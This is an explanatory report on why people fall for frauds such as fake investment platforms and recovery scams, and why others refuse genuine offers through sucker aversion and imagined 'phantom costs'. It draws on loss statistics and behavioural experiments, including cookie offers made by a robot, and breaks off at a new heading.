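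### What a warning would have to do

Someone in Cowles's position mainly needs to be interrupted. A friend who insists on a break, or a bank that delays a large withdrawal, might help even without knowing about the fraud. If people accept a story most easily while nothing is at stake, a dating site that warned its users before their first conversation might do more good than a bank that warned them when they first sent money.

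Many people already know the usual advice. The Global Anti-Scam Alliance's *Global State of Scams* (2025) surveyed 46,000 adults, and 93% said they took at least one step to check whether an offer was genuine. Many relied on weak checks, such as looking for spelling mistakes (27%). In the alliance's *State of Scams New Zealand Report*, 44% of adults said they followed the rule that an offer that seems too good to be true probably is.

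Making people more suspicious may also do little to change their behaviour. Nolte and colleagues asked half of their participants to imagine summing up the letter for friends or family, and the other half to concentrate on its details. More people in the first group recognised the scam (78%, compared with 71% in the second), and their average willingness to call was slightly lower (3.51, compared with 3.78, on a scale from 1 to 7), but both differences were small enough to be due to chance.

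Partial belief would explain why a general warning might fail. Suppose Eve thinks there is a 30% chance that Michael is genuine, and a warning lowers this to 10%. She now thinks he is very probably a fraud, but she still pays because 10% is well above her break-even point of 2.4%. A warning could stop her by bringing the probability close to zero, as the police did with the image search, or by explaining that more requests will follow the £1,200, which would raise her estimate of the cost.

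If Levy is right, even good evidence may be unwelcome, because accepting it means losing something the victim values. Mercier said that arguments are unlikely to change the beliefs of people who join cults, since arguments did not create those beliefs, and that these people need another source of what the group gives them. For Eve, that would have meant company. A warning message can't provide that, but a friend who visited every week might have made Michael's next request easier to refuse.

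## Who loses money, and why do the losses grow?

Fake investments cost their victims far more than fake prizes do. Americans reported losing $15.9 billion to fraud in 2025, about half of it to fake investments, according to *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), testimony to Congress by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which counts complaints about internet crime, lists $8.65 billion in losses to investment fraud and only $194 million to lottery, sweepstakes and inheritance fraud. The FTC's database includes some of the FBI's complaints, so adding the two investment figures would count many losses twice.

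Investment fraud has more victims than lottery and prize fraud, and they typically lose more. The FBI's figures average about $118,500 per complaint for investment fraud and $34,500 for lottery and similar fraud. A few very large losses raise these averages. *Top Scams of 2025* (2026), which uses a different set of complaints, gives median losses of $30,000 for investments and $950 for prizes.

British figures also include the number of payments. The table comes from the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) by UK Finance, the banks' trade association, and covers frauds in which victims transferred the money themselves.

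| Type of fraud | Cases in 2025 | Total lost | Average loss per case | Payments per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | 175,809 | £118.1m | £670 | 1.5 |
| Advance-fee | 24,080 | £58.4m | £2,430 | 3.5 |
| Romance | 6,335 | £39.2m | £6,190 | 9.7 |
| Investment | 14,893 | £221.5m | £14,870 | 3.8 |

In the first half of 2026, people lost another £126.3 million to investment fraud and £34 million to advance-fee fraud, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026). The advance-fee figure was 73% higher than a year earlier. UK Finance counts both lottery frauds and deposits on nonexistent cars and holiday homes as advance-fee fraud, and it thinks the deposits caused a similar rise in 2025, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that more people are falling for fake lotteries.

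### The losses nobody reports

Most victims never complain to anyone official. In FTC surveys, only 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud had told a government body or a Better Business Bureau, an American organisation that handles complaints about companies. Another study matched customer records from nine FTC court cases against the complaints the agency had received. About 2% of victims had complained in cases where the average loss was under $1,000, and 6.7% where it was higher.

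None of those nine cases had an average loss of $10,000 or more. This is a serious gap, because losses of that size made up 93% of the money people reported losing in 2024. In a report on older consumers, the FTC (2025) shows that estimates of total losses depend heavily on how often people report large ones. Americans lost $195.9 billion to fraud that year if people report only 6.7% of all losses over $1,000, but $31.3 billion if everyone who loses $10,000 or more reports it.

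### Age, money and knowledge

Older people are less likely than younger ones to report losing money to fraud, after allowing for the size of each age group. In 2024, 74% of fraud reports from Americans aged 60 and over involved no loss. Older people may be better at spotting fraud, or just more willing to report an attempt that failed, and the FTC can't tell which.

When older people do lose money, they lose more than younger people. The median reported loss was $900 for people aged 60 and over and $1,650 for those over 80. This is probably partly because older people have more retirement savings to lose.

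Victims' ages vary by type of fraud. People aged 60 and over were nearly three times as likely as younger adults to report losing money to prize or lottery fraud, but much less likely to report losing it to investment fraud. Older people still lost more in total to investment fraud than to any other kind, because the individual losses were so large.

Investment-fraud victims also seem to know more about finance than lottery-fraud victims, judging by a study that McAlvanah and colleagues cite. Teaching basic finance might therefore help lottery-fraud victims, but investment-fraud victims mostly know the basics already. The findings on education are too small and inconsistent to add much.

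Studies have also linked fraud to financial fragility, which roughly means having little money to fall back on. Loneliness seems to have mattered for Eve, but its role is harder to study because fraudsters also isolate their victims by asking for secrecy. If a survey finds that victims are isolated afterwards, the fraud may have caused the isolation.

### Who withdraws in time?

The FINRA Foundation, a charity set up by the body that oversees American stockbrokers, has studied whether fraud victims see the world differently from other people. DeLiema, Fletcher and colleagues (2025) surveyed 3,087 American adults online for *Exposed to Scams*, and 19% said they had lost money to fraud in the past year. The researchers expected people who believe the world is just to be easier to cheat, because they might trust others more.

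In the survey, people who saw the world as unfair were more likely to have lost money. Among the quarter who held this view most strongly, 25% had lost money, compared with 17% of the quarter who held it least. People who thought that one person can get rich only at another's expense were also more likely to be victims (25%, compared with 14%). After adjusting for race, age, gender and income, both gaps narrowed to 21% against 14%. Respect for authority made no detectable difference, even though many frauds rely on someone posing as an official.

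DeLiema and colleagues suggest that people who see things in black and white explain away warning signs. They acknowledge a simpler explanation, which is that losing your savings to a thief makes the world look less fair. The comparison also counts everyone who lost nothing as a non-victim, and the survey can't separate those who resisted fraud from those no fraudster ever approached.

Conversations with people who did hear from a fraudster are more informative about this, though less systematic. FTC staff phone older people who have paid, or are about to pay, callers posing as FTC officials. Many said they had believed the caller worked for the government, and that threats of legal action had made them act before they could think or talk to their family. Others came across a warning on the FTC's website in time and hung up. In these accounts, whether people lost money often depended on whether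 something from outside interrupted the fraud, which could happen to a careful person or a careless one.

### A fake investment, step by step

The FBI attributes $7.2 billion of losses in 2025 to fake cryptocurrency investments. The largest investment frauds usually begin with a message on a dating app or social network. The fraudsters move the conversation to a private messaging service and introduce the victim to supposed experts. The victim then sends money to a fake trading platform that displays invented profits. The fraudsters may offer loans so the victim can invest more. When the victim tries to withdraw money, they demand taxes and fees.

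Maria, an invented victim, has a new online friend who persuades her to deposit $500 on a platform. Two weeks later it shows a balance of $650. Her friend suggests that she withdraw $200 to see that it works, and the money arrives the next day. Maria then deposits $20,000 of her savings. The balance climbs to $45,000, but when she asks for it, the platform's operators demand $4,500 in tax first.

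The displayed profit should have worried her, because a gain of 30% in two weeks is rare on a real exchange and a fraudster can type in any number he likes. The withdrawal is useful evidence only if a fraudster would have been unlikely to pay it. It looks much more convincing than the displayed profit because real money reached her bank account.

Suppose a genuine platform has a 99% chance of paying out the $200, and a fraudulent one has a 90% chance. The likelihood ratio is 1.1, so if Maria had thought there was a 20% chance that the platform was genuine, the payout should raise her estimate to only 22%. If she instead assumes that only 5% of fraudsters would ever give money back, the ratio is about 20 and her estimate rises to 83%, which makes the deposit look much safer than it is.

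The fraudster has good reason to pay. The $200 comes out of Maria's own $500, and he hopes she will deposit $20,000. Paying her is worthwhile if it raises the chance of that deposit by more than one percentage point (200 divided by 20,000). Even paying out the whole $650 would be worthwhile if it raised the chance by more than 3.25 points.

A withdrawal is strong evidence that a platform is genuine only when a fraudster would lose by paying it. If Maria got her $20,000 back, and a fraudster would have had no reason to expect a larger deposit later, she could be fairly confident that the platform was genuine, but she would have to risk the $20,000 to find out.

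British investment frauds now involve more payments per case, which gives the average victim more chances to stop. In UK Finance's data, the average case involved 2.4 payments of about £5,500 each in 2020 and 3.8 payments of about £3,900 each in 2025. Fraudsters may have learned to increase their requests gradually, or they may be splitting payments to avoid the banks' checks.

### Why people keep paying

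Maria has lost $20,300 by the time the platform asks for tax. This is a sunk cost, meaning nothing she decides now can undo it, so it shouldn't affect whether she pays the $4,500. In practice, earlier losses often do affect such decisions, as they did for some of the Exeter interviewees, because stopping means admitting that the money is gone.

But someone who ignored sunk costs could also keep paying. The fee is a tenth of the $45,000 balance, so it looks worth paying if the chance of getting the balance is above 10%. If Maria puts the chance at 15%, she pays. The platform then asks for a $4,500 "security deposit", and by the same calculation she pays again. After ten such fees she would have spent $45,000, as much as the balance.

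Her mistake is leaving the probability that the platform is genuine at 15%. Suppose 5% of genuine platforms would ask for a second fee, compared with 90% of fraudulent ones. The second request should lower her estimate from 15% to about 1%, below the 10% she needs. She could also ask the platform to take the fee out of her balance. A platform that held $45,000 of her money could usually do this, but a fraudulent one couldn't because the balance doesn't exist.

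Shame makes it harder for anyone to step in. Most victims tell only family or friends, if they tell anyone, and a victim who has hidden the first payment from her husband can't easily ask him about the second. When someone else reported a fraud on behalf of a person over 80, the median loss was $6,000, compared with $1,650 for that age group as a whole. Perhaps relatives discover large losses that the victim would have kept quiet about, or report only the large ones.

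### Paying to get the money back

Victims of investment fraud also attract a second fraud, in which someone offers to recover the lost money for a fee. If Maria paid the tax, she has lost $24,800, and an offer to recover it for $1,500 seems worth taking if it has more than a 6% chance of success.

This offer is more believable than a lottery win because people sometimes get their money back. British banks returned 48% of reported investment-fraud losses to victims in 2025. A victim who has heard this might reasonably think 6% is a low threshold. But those refunds came through the banks, which don't require victims to pay a $1,500 fee.

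Maria should also ask how the stranger knows that she lost anything. He may have bought her name from another fraudster, or he may be the one who defrauded her. If she was too ashamed to tell anyone about it, hardly anyone else could know.

### Attempts to interrupt a fraud

Since 2024, the FBI's Operation Level Up has been contacting people who appear to be in the middle of a cryptocurrency investment fraud. It notified 3,780 victims in 2025, and 78% of them did not know that someone was defrauding them. This is some evidence against applying Levy's idea of a bet to these frauds, since most of the victims seem to have believed in their investments. However, people may not want to tell an FBI agent that they had doubts.

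The FBI estimates that the 2025 notifications saved victims $225.9 million, or about $60,000 each. One man was about to cash out $750,000 from his retirement account. The total is much less certain than the individual stories, because the FBI had to guess how much more people would have lost. Some would have run out of money or become suspicious anyway, and the FBI had no comparison group of victims it didn't notify.

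A genuine warning call from a federal agent is hard to verify, because impersonation scammers also claim to be federal agents and say that the victim's money is in danger. FTC staff report that they often struggle to convince people that they really work for the agency. A victim who has just learned to distrust such calls may hang up on a real agent.

Warnings from banks may have reduced fraud in which criminals pose as police or bank staff. Cases fell from 29,406 in 2021 to 6,016 in 2025, and UK Finance thinks advertising campaigns and warnings at the time of payment are the likely cause. They taught customers how real banks behave, which is easier to apply than general advice to be careful. But invoice fraud and fraud by people posing as chief executives, which mostly cost businesses money, also fell by about half over the same period, and consumer advertising probably doesn't explain that.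 Investment fraud rose from 12,074 cases to 14,893.

Banks can also freeze a payment after it has left the account. The FBI tried this in 3,900 cases in 2025 and froze 58% of the money. It works only if the victim notices the fraud quickly, and victims of investment fraud usually take longer. Of the 642 cases involving people aged 60 and over, only 64 were investment frauds.

None of these figures comes from a randomised trial, so it is hard to say how much each measure helps. The closest test of a second opinion is Nolte and colleagues' experiment with imagined friends and family. It found no clear effect, but a real friend, unlike an imagined one, can disagree. To test delays, a bank could hold a random half of suspicious payments for a day and compare customers' losses in the two groups. It would also have to count the genuine investments and house purchases that the delay spoiled.

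## Why do people refuse offers that would benefit them?

Warnings and delays can lead people to refuse genuine offers as well as fraudulent ones, and many people turn down good offers without any warning. Some would so hate to find out they had been cheated that they refuse a risk they would happily take on a coin toss, which is called sucker aversion. Others think nobody would be so generous without a reason, so they imagine a hidden drawback, which psychologists call a phantom cost.

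Sucker aversion and phantom costs can lead to the same refusal, but they affect the calculation differently. Someone who cares only about money accepts when pB is greater than c. Suppose a broken promise would also hurt her as much as losing another s dollars. She then accepts only if

pB − c − (1 − p)s > 0,

which raises her break-even probability from c/B to (c + s)/(B + s). For the stranger who asks for 1,000 dollars and promises a million, an s of 1,000 raises it from 0.001 to about 0.002. With a phantom cost, she suspects that accepting has a probability q of bringing some hidden harm worth H dollars, so she subtracts qH from the value of the offer.

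An experimenter can study sucker aversion, the dislike of being cheated, by telling people the exact odds, which leaves them little to imagine. A source who gives a good reason for his generosity should reduce the phantom cost, meaning the hidden drawbacks people imagine in an offer, but they would still hate to be cheated.

### Why being duped feels worse than bad luck

Vohs, Baumeister and Chin (2007), in *Feeling Duped*, describe an unpleasant emotion that people have when they think someone has taken advantage of them, partly because of their own decisions. They half-jokingly call the motive to avoid this feeling sugrophobia. They think people with a lot of it are sceptical of possible deals, while those with very little may not even notice when someone has duped them.

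Knowable Magazine's *The sucker's dilemma* compares losing $100 to a pickpocket with giving $100 to a fake charity. Many people would find giving to the fake charity worse. The pickpocket's victim only walked down a street, but the donor chose to hand over the money. Vohs told the magazine that people who feel duped see themselves as partly complicit.

In *The Sucker Norm*, the law professor Tess Wilkinson-Ryan (2009) points out that someone whose lottery ticket loses doesn't feel like a sucker, but someone who discovers that his ticket was fake does, although both have lost the price of a ticket. She thinks regret is sharper after a fraud because the victim can so easily imagine having said no. Similarly, missing a plane by five minutes is more annoying than missing it by an hour.

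Other people often blame the victim too. In a 2014 study by Wilkinson-Ryan that Knowable Magazine describes, people read about a customer whose credit card agreement had unfair terms hidden in the small print. Most blamed the customer for not reading it more thoroughly, even though many of them said it was unreasonable to expect anyone to find the terms.

Feeling foolish can be useful if it makes people check more carefully next time. But someone who took a good bet and lost may have nothing to learn, and Vohs and her colleagues think that going over what happened can worsen the fear of being duped (sugrophobia). People who refuse good offers rarely find out what they missed, so they have far fewer chances to regret refusing.

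### Working with a lazy partner

Kerr (1983), in *Motivation losses in task-performing groups*, showed that people will give up money to avoid being the sucker in a team, which he called the sucker effect. Participants squeezed rubber balls to pump air, and could earn money according to how much they and an unseen partner pumped in 30 seconds. Those who thought their partner was bad at the task pumped hard, while those who thought their partner was capable but lazy pumped less, even though this reduced their own chance of earning money. The effect was particularly strong in men.

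A weak partner and a lazy one contribute equally little, so participants must also have cared about why their partner wasn't helping. But some may have stopped working in the hope that the lazy partner would start, rather than to avoid a feeling. That hope would make no sense with a partner who couldn't do any better.

The sucker effect also depends on what people believe about work. Abele and Diehl (2008), in *Finding Teammates Who Are Not Prone to Sucker and Free-Rider Effects*, studied male students whose capable partner contributed less than they did. The researchers expected students who thought rewards should match effort to be especially put off, and students who thought hard work is rewarded in the long run to mind less. Both beliefs changed the size of the effect, as did the belief that work is a moral duty, but each did so in a different way.

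Some people refuse to cooperate because they want to benefit from other people's work without doing any themselves, rather than because they fear being suckers. Wilkinson-Ryan notes that several studies designed to compare these motives found that greed mattered more than fear.

### Trusting a person or a lottery

Offers usually involve a choice between keeping something and risking it on someone else's honesty. Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Trust, risk and betrayal*, set up this choice with real money. The first player could take a certain $10, which also gave the second player $10, or trust the second player. If trusted, the second player could honor that trust by choosing $15 for each of them or betray it by taking $22 and leaving the first player $8.

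Bohnet and Zeckhauser asked each first player how likely a good outcome would have to be before he would give up a certain $10. If the real chance was at least that high, he took the risk, and otherwise he got the $10. His answer couldn't change the real chance, so his best policy was to state his true threshold, even if he expected most people to cheat.

Bohnet and Zeckhauser asked people how likely a $15 payoff would have to be for them to give up a certain $10, if they would otherwise get $8. Someone who cared only about average winnings would ask for a chance of about 29%. The 31 people whose payoff depended on trusting another player asked for 54% on average. When a lottery decided the outcome for both players instead, a group of 29 asked for 32%. Another 25 people, who played a lottery with no second player, asked for 37%. Ordinary dislike of risk therefore explains little of why the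 first group asked for 54%. Bohnet and Zeckhauser attribute the difference to betrayal aversion, meaning that people suffer a loss beyond the money when another person betrays their trust.

If each dollar is worth the same to a player, these thresholds suggest that betrayal hurts about as much as losing another $3.50. The 54% threshold means that getting $8 from a cheat feels like getting about $4.10, while the 32% threshold means that getting $8 from a lottery feels like getting about $7.65.

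Nine of the 31 second players were trustworthy, almost exactly the share at which trusting breaks even, so people who refused to trust lost very little on average. If half the second players had been trustworthy, trusting them would have paid $11.50 on average, but someone who required at least 54% to be trustworthy would have refused and received only $10.

This experiment was small, the three groups took part in separate sessions, and the wording differed slightly between them. People in the trust game had to give the lowest chance they would accept of meeting someone who had made the trustworthy choice, and some may have answered with the share of people who ought to be trustworthy. However, Bohnet, Greig and colleagues (2008), in *Betrayal Aversion*, repeated the comparison in Brazil, China, Oman, Switzerland, Turkey and the United States, and again found generally higher thresholds when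 another person decided the outcome.

In an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Effron and Dale Miller, an investor could keep $10 or transfer it to a partner, with a 30% chance of getting back $8 and a 70% chance of getting back $15. (Participants played for points, but Wilkinson-Ryan describes the experiment in dollars in *Don’t let them fool you*.) Transferring the money was a good bet, with an average return of $12.90. Investors knew the odds, which were the same whether their partner or a computer chose the outcome, but they were significantly more willing to transfer the money if a computer would choose at random. When the researchers asked about their reasoning, the explanation that stood out was that investors expected to blame themselves for trusting the wrong person.

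People also refuse money when there is no risk. In a 1995 experiment that Wilkinson-Ryan reviews, one player was offered a share of a sum of money and could reject it, leaving both players with nothing. When a computer had picked the split at random, most players said they would accept any share. When another player had picked it, they were much more likely to reject anything well below half. They gave up a certain gain to avoid accepting unfair treatment. A phantom cost can't explain this, because they had no hidden danger to worry about.

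### A small risk of fraud

Wilkinson-Ryan's *Fool Proof* describes the example closest to an ordinary investment. Participants imagined that they had $100 and could put some of it into a new company. An expert panel estimated an 80% chance that they would get their money back, a 15% chance that they would double it and a 5% chance that they would lose it all. Those told that they could lose everything because the founders might have overestimated demand for the product invested about $60, while those told that the founders might be frauds invested about $37. Wilkinson-Ryan credits the study to two Stanford psychologists, apparently Effron and Miller again.

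The investment earns 10% on average in both versions, so the people who worried about fraud gave up an expected $2.30. The loss is small, but someone who made all her investments this way would lose much more over a lifetime.

However, the people who invested $37 may not have believed the risks were equal. An expert panel can study the demand for a product, but frauds try to hide from expert panels. If the real chance of fraud were 15%, and the chance of getting the money back were lower by the same amount, the investment would earn nothing on average. Wilkinson-Ryan also mentions that people might reasonably want to avoid the embarrassment of being associated with a scam.

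Kelly and Meier-Scherling (2025), in *Financial Deception*, asked 139 people with some investments which of two imaginary losses of the same size would make them sadder. In one pair, a financial adviser either spent the client's money on himself or invested it honestly and lost it. The theft would make 122 people sadder, and the honest failure 6. In another pair, the loss came from either accounting fraud at a company or a natural disaster. The fraud would make 100 people sadder, and the disaster 14.

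In a second survey, the researchers judged that about 38% of people had bad feelings about fraud that were at least partly directed at themselves, such as embarrassment at missing the warning signs. For 87%, the feelings were at least partly about what someone else had done. So self-blame is one reason fraud hurts more than bad luck, but anger at the person responsible seems more common.

Kelly and Meier-Scherling then estimated how much this matters for investment. In their model, someone who minds fraud no more than any other loss will buy shares expected to earn about 1 percentage point more than a safe investment, while someone with the median aversion to fraud needs over 15 points. This estimate is probably wrong, because their printed formula seems to measure aversion backwards. Someone who says that losing 20% to fraud hurts as much as an ordinary loss of 50% scores 4.5. Someone who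 says it hurts only as much as an ordinary loss of 30% should score lower, but scores 7.8. It would also be surprising if the typical person in their survey refused to buy shares, since everyone surveyed claimed to have investments beyond a bank account.

### After Madoff

Bernard Madoff's Ponzi scheme, the largest known, paid earlier investors with money from later ones. After it collapsed in 2008, people who lived near many of his clients withdrew more money from other investment advisers than people with similar finances elsewhere did. They withdrew $363 billion and put much of it in banks, according to Knowable Magazine. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Trust Busting* (2016) reports that advisers whose clients were one standard deviation more exposed to the fraud were almost 50% more likely to close. Advisers who also helped their clients with financial planning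 suffered very little.

Anyone who read a newspaper could learn that Madoff had fooled the regulators, so people who lived near his victims had little extra evidence about their own advisers. When they withdrew money, they were probably reacting partly to seeing the damage up close. We can't tell from the withdrawals whether they dreaded the humiliation of being cheated or had come to think that fraud was more likely. According to Knowable Magazine, many of them probably missed large gains when the stock market recovered, though nobody in 2008 knew when the recovery would come.

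### When the fear takes over

In *Fool Proof*, Wilkinson-Ryan argues that the risk of being a sucker should be one consideration among many, but people often treat it as a reason to refuse outright. For example, people who want to help the poor often prefer to give tins of food rather than cash, which a recipient could misuse. Food banks prefer cash because they buy in bulk and know what their clients need. The donors protect themselves against a small risk of abuse by making their gifts less valuable.

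The same fear of being cheated can make people reject deals that would benefit them. Wilkinson-Ryan cites experiments by the economist Richard Thaler in which people would pay more for a beer from a resort hotel than for the same beer from a small shop. A thirsty person may therefore refuse a beer that is worth the price to him because he thinks the shop is overcharging.

She also thinks the fear depends on who might cheat. As a university teacher, she would be frustrated if senior administrators exploited her, but humiliated if her students did. If she is right, s is larger when the source has lower status than the recipient, even if the money at stake is the same. This is plausible, but it needs testing because the example is about her own feelings.

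According to the review *Suckers in Law*, most people dislike feeling exploited, but subtle details of a situation can trigger the feeling or prevent it. It is therefore easy to attribute a refusal to sucker aversion afterwards, but harder to predict which offers will trigger it. The experiments with fixed odds are more convincing because the researchers changed only who or what decided the outcome.

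### Two dollars to eat a cookie

Suspicion of hidden drawbacks, or "phantom costs", can put people off an offer even if they have no particular fear of humiliation. *People Reject Free Money and Cheap Deals Because They Infer Phantom Costs* (Vonasch, Mofradidoost and Gray, 2024) reports ten experiments with 4,205 people. In the first, a student told people sitting alone on a university campus that he had cookies left over from a meal with friends. He offered some of them a free cookie and offered others $2 to eat one. Of those offered only a cookie, 39.4% ate it, compared with 20.5% of those also offered money. Many of those who refused said they thought something was wrong with the cookies.

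This was the only experiment in which people made a real choice, and it has some weaknesses. "Would you like one?" sounds like a friendly gesture, while "I'll pay you to eat a cookie" sounds odd even apart from the money. The researchers had planned to approach 100 people but then added 100 more. If they had already looked at the first results, the evidence is weaker than it seems. They also report two different significance tests for the same comparison, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.012, though either would make chance an unlikely explanation.

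In the other nine experiments, people read about imaginary offers and said what they would do. They were less willing to eat a stranger's ice cream, let a stranger into their building or accept a lift from a fellow passenger when the other person offered them $100 to do it. In the ice cream experiment, 71% of those offered the money mentioned a risk when explaining their decision, compared with 46% of those offered only the ice cream.

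High wages had a similar effect. Participants imagined being building workers who usually earned $15 an hour, and saw a job that paid between $5 and $960 an hour. Interest rose with the wage up to about $35 and then fell. On a scale from −10 to 10, their average willingness to take the job was 4.09 at $15 an hour and 0.58 at $960. Since that last average is still slightly above zero, the high wage made people hesitate more than it made them refuse.

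A survey of 505 Iranians about a cleaning job showed a similar pattern. On a scale from 1 to 7, willingness to take the job was 5.01 at the normal wage, 5.67 at twice that wage and 4.50 at twenty times. The highest wage was worth only about 24 dollars an hour, so people were judging the offer more by what the job usually pays than by the absolute amount.

### How generosity becomes a cost

Vonasch and his colleagues explain these results with a model that assumes people expect each side of a business deal to look after its own interests. If an employer offers $250 an hour to a driver who would work for $20, he seems to be acting against his own interests, so the driver wonders why.

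The driver may find a sufficient explanation for the generous offer. The employer might be her mother, or a foreigner who doesn't know what drivers earn. If she can't find an explanation, she assumes the employer has a reason he isn't telling her. Perhaps the cargo is illegal or the road is dangerous. These imagined drawbacks are called phantom costs, though they may turn out to be real.

She then weighs the imagined costs against the attraction of the money. The difference is what the researchers call the net psychological value of the offer:

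net value = attraction of the money − phantom costs.

Each extra dollar adds less attraction than the one before. People have little generosity to explain when the wage is below normal, but phantom costs rise steeply once it is above normal. The offer's net value therefore rises at first, levels off, and falls once an extra dollar adds more suspicion than attraction. For example, if raising the wage from $40 to $100 adds 3 points of attraction and 5 points of suspicion, the driver becomes less willing to take the job.

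The model has no exact point where this happens, because people differ in how much they want the money and how suspicious they are. In one experiment, the researchers raised the building worker's wage only from $15 to $22. People who generally distrusted others imagined clearly more hidden drawbacks at the higher wage, while the increase among trusting people was small enough to be due to chance. The distrustful people were just as pleased by the money as the trusting people. The researchers suggest, but didn't test, that greedy or desperate people may overlook phantom costs because they focus on the money.

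The model also predicts that people will be less suspicious when the source doesn't seem to have interests of its own, as with a small child or perhaps a machine.

### What an explanation changes

If people are suspicious because they lack an explanation, giving them one should make them less suspicious. In one experiment, a woman in a park recommended a path with a nice view. She offered some participants $20 to walk down it, and told some of them that she was on a game show and would win if they did. In another experiment, people chose among flights in Indonesia that usually cost $200 to $300. The cheapest flight cost either $205 or $15, and some of those who saw the $15 flight read in a guidebook that the airline was cheap because its seats were small and uncomfortable.

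| Offer | Willingness to walk the path (−3 to 3) | Willingness to take the flight (−10 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.56 | 5.26 |
| Very generous, no explanation | −0.56 | −1.07 |
| Very generous, with an explanation | 0.70 | 1.44 |

The explanations restored only part of the lost interest, about 60% for the path and 40% for the flight. Being told the seats were uncomfortable made the cheap flight more attractive because people had been imagining something worse, such as frequent crashes. Some of the remaining reluctance may have been about the seats themselves.

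### Other reasons for saying no

People might also refuse a generous offer because they don't want to owe anyone a favour, as the psychologist Rachel McCloy suggests in Scientific American's *Phantom Costs Explain Why Some Deals Seem ‘Too Good to Be True’*. This could explain why some people refuse cookies and lifts, but it is a weaker explanation for refusing the cheap flight, since few people feel indebted to an airline.

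People may also refuse free offers because, with no price to consider, they think more about drawbacks such as travelling time. Fan, Cai and Bodenhausen suggested this after finding that students were less interested in a free class about 40 minutes away than in the same class for $2, according to Kellogg Insight's *How Offering a Product for Free Can Backfire* (2022). When the class was online, students preferred it free. In a similar experiment with a class an hour away, students who had to remember an 11-digit number preferred the free class, presumably because they had less attention to spare for the journey.

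These students could see the drawbacks, so they didn't have to imagine any. In a related experiment, people preferred paying a small sum for a new vaccine to getting it free, but said they weren't sceptical about the price. So a free offer can lose support without making people suspicious. But this can't explain why people disliked a $15 flight or a $960 wage, since neither was free.

The evidence for phantom costs would be stronger if more experiments involved real choices and more of the work came from independent researchers. Young (2024), in *Overly good deals put us off*, notes that most of the experiments were hypothetical and that some of the offers were extreme. Vonasch says in Scoop's *Sweet Deals of Extra Cash And Freebies Raise Suspicions, Canterbury-led Study Shows* that a similar study in New Zealand had the same result. He also co-wrote a later study with Lebrun and Bartneck,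 which compares a human's offer of a parking space with robots' offers.

### When is suspicion sound?

An unusually generous offer is a bad sign if people with something to hide are more likely to make it than people without. For the same reason, buyers wonder why someone would sell a good car cheaply. Someone visiting a friend has little reason to pay $100 to get into the building, since the friend will soon come down to open the door, but a burglar might think it worth the money. Participants who refused to open the door for $100 were probably right.

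The cookie case is less clear. Suppose a bad cookie would do someone as much harm as losing $500. The extra $2 is then worth having unless it raises the chance of a bad cookie by more than 0.4 percentage points (2 divided by 500). A careful person could easily think it does, since hardly anyone pays strangers to eat good cookies.

The cookies were fine, but the people who suspected a hidden motive were right, because the student was running a psychology experiment. The researchers excluded four people from the results for guessing this. The others could tell that his story left something out, but many of them imagined a reason worse than the real one. Some hidden reasons are harmless, so a recipient who can't explain an offer should ask how likely the harmful ones are.

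Suspicion is most likely to be a serious mistake when the benefit is large, honest sources sometimes make such offers, and checking is easy. Forty hours at $960 an hour come to $38,400, compared with $600 at the normal wage. The advertisement could be a fraud, but some participants thought it might be a misprint, in which case there may still be an ordinary job on offer. Participants could say only how willing they were to take the job. A real building worker could look up the company and talk to someone who had worked there, which would take an hour or two. Refusing without checking would be sensible only if he thought the offer was extremely unlikely to be genuine.

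Someone who refuses a bet out of sucker aversion isn't necessarily making a mistake, because the extra pain of being cheated is real. But she is if she overestimates how bad she would feel, or forgets that she would soon get over it. The pain also matters less as the stakes rise, unless it rises with them. A recipient who would pay $3.50 to avoid a betrayal has a good reason to turn down a gain of $2, but not a gain of $2,000.

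### Explanations from fraudsters

Vonasch and his colleagues think that imagining phantom costs can protect people from fraud. But a fraudster can remove this protection by explaining why his offer is so generous. The Nigerian prince says he needs a foreign bank account to get his money out of the country. This story takes little effort to tell, and it explains why he would give a stranger a large share of a fortune.

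Young also notes that a false explanation might persuade people to accept a suspiciously good deal. The park experiment gives some support for this, because the woman's story about a game show made people much more willing to go, even though her word was the only evidence for it. She could have told the same story if she had an accomplice waiting down the path to rob people, as some participants feared. In the flight experiment, the explanation came from a guidebook, which had less reason than the airline to mislead anyone.

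An explanation for a generous offer should make the recipient more confident that the offer is genuine only to the extent that honest sources are more likely than dishonest ones to give it. If 80% of honest sources and 60% of fraudsters can explain their generosity convincingly, hearing a convincing explanation multiplies those odds by only about 1.3, which raises a 5% chance to about 6.6%. Admitting a small flaw, such as uncomfortable seats, is no better evidence if a fraudster can admit to the same flaw.

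It helps if the explanation implies something the recipient can check without relying on the source. An airline with tiny seats should have plenty of complaints about them from past passengers, and its other flights should be cheap too. A game show should have a producer the recipient can reach at a television company, using a phone number that the woman in the park didn't provide.

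## How do people judge offers and advice from machines?

The phantom-cost model predicts that people will be less suspicious of a generous offer when the source seems to have no interests of its own, as a machine might. Vonasch and other researchers at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand have tested this prediction with robots.

### A cookie from a robot

In *Too good to be true*, Lebrun, Vonasch and Bartneck (2024) repeated the cookie experiment with a young man and with Nao, a humanoid robot 58 centimetres tall. Each offered some people just a cookie and others a cookie plus 2 dollars for eating it. Online, 466 Americans saw a picture of the man or the robot and said what they would do. Another 224 people, nearly all students, met one of them on campus and could eat a real cookie. An experimenter sitting a few metres away secretly operated the robot.

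| Who made the offer | Accepted the cookie alone | Accepted the cookie with $2 |
|---|---|---|
| Man, online | 26% | 12% |
| Robot, online | 53% | 40% |
| Man, on campus | 65% | 24% |
| Robot, on campus | 61% | 30% |

The money put people off in every case. On campus it also made them about equally suspicious of the man and the robot. Adding 2 dollars raised the share of people who gave suspicion as a reason for their decision from 7% to 41% for the man and from 13% to 47% for the robot.

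Online, people accepted the robot's offers much more often than the man's, but the difference may have had little to do with motives. About 54% of those who saw the man mentioned not taking food from strangers, compared with 16% of those who saw the robot. Many people seem to have a rule about strangers that doesn't apply to robots. On campus, hardly anyone mentioned the rule.

The campus results have a different weakness because the people who stopped for the robot may have been unusually curious about it or unusually trusting. The researchers counted 388 people who noticed the robot and walked on, but only 17 who did the same with the man.

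### A car for 5,000 dollars

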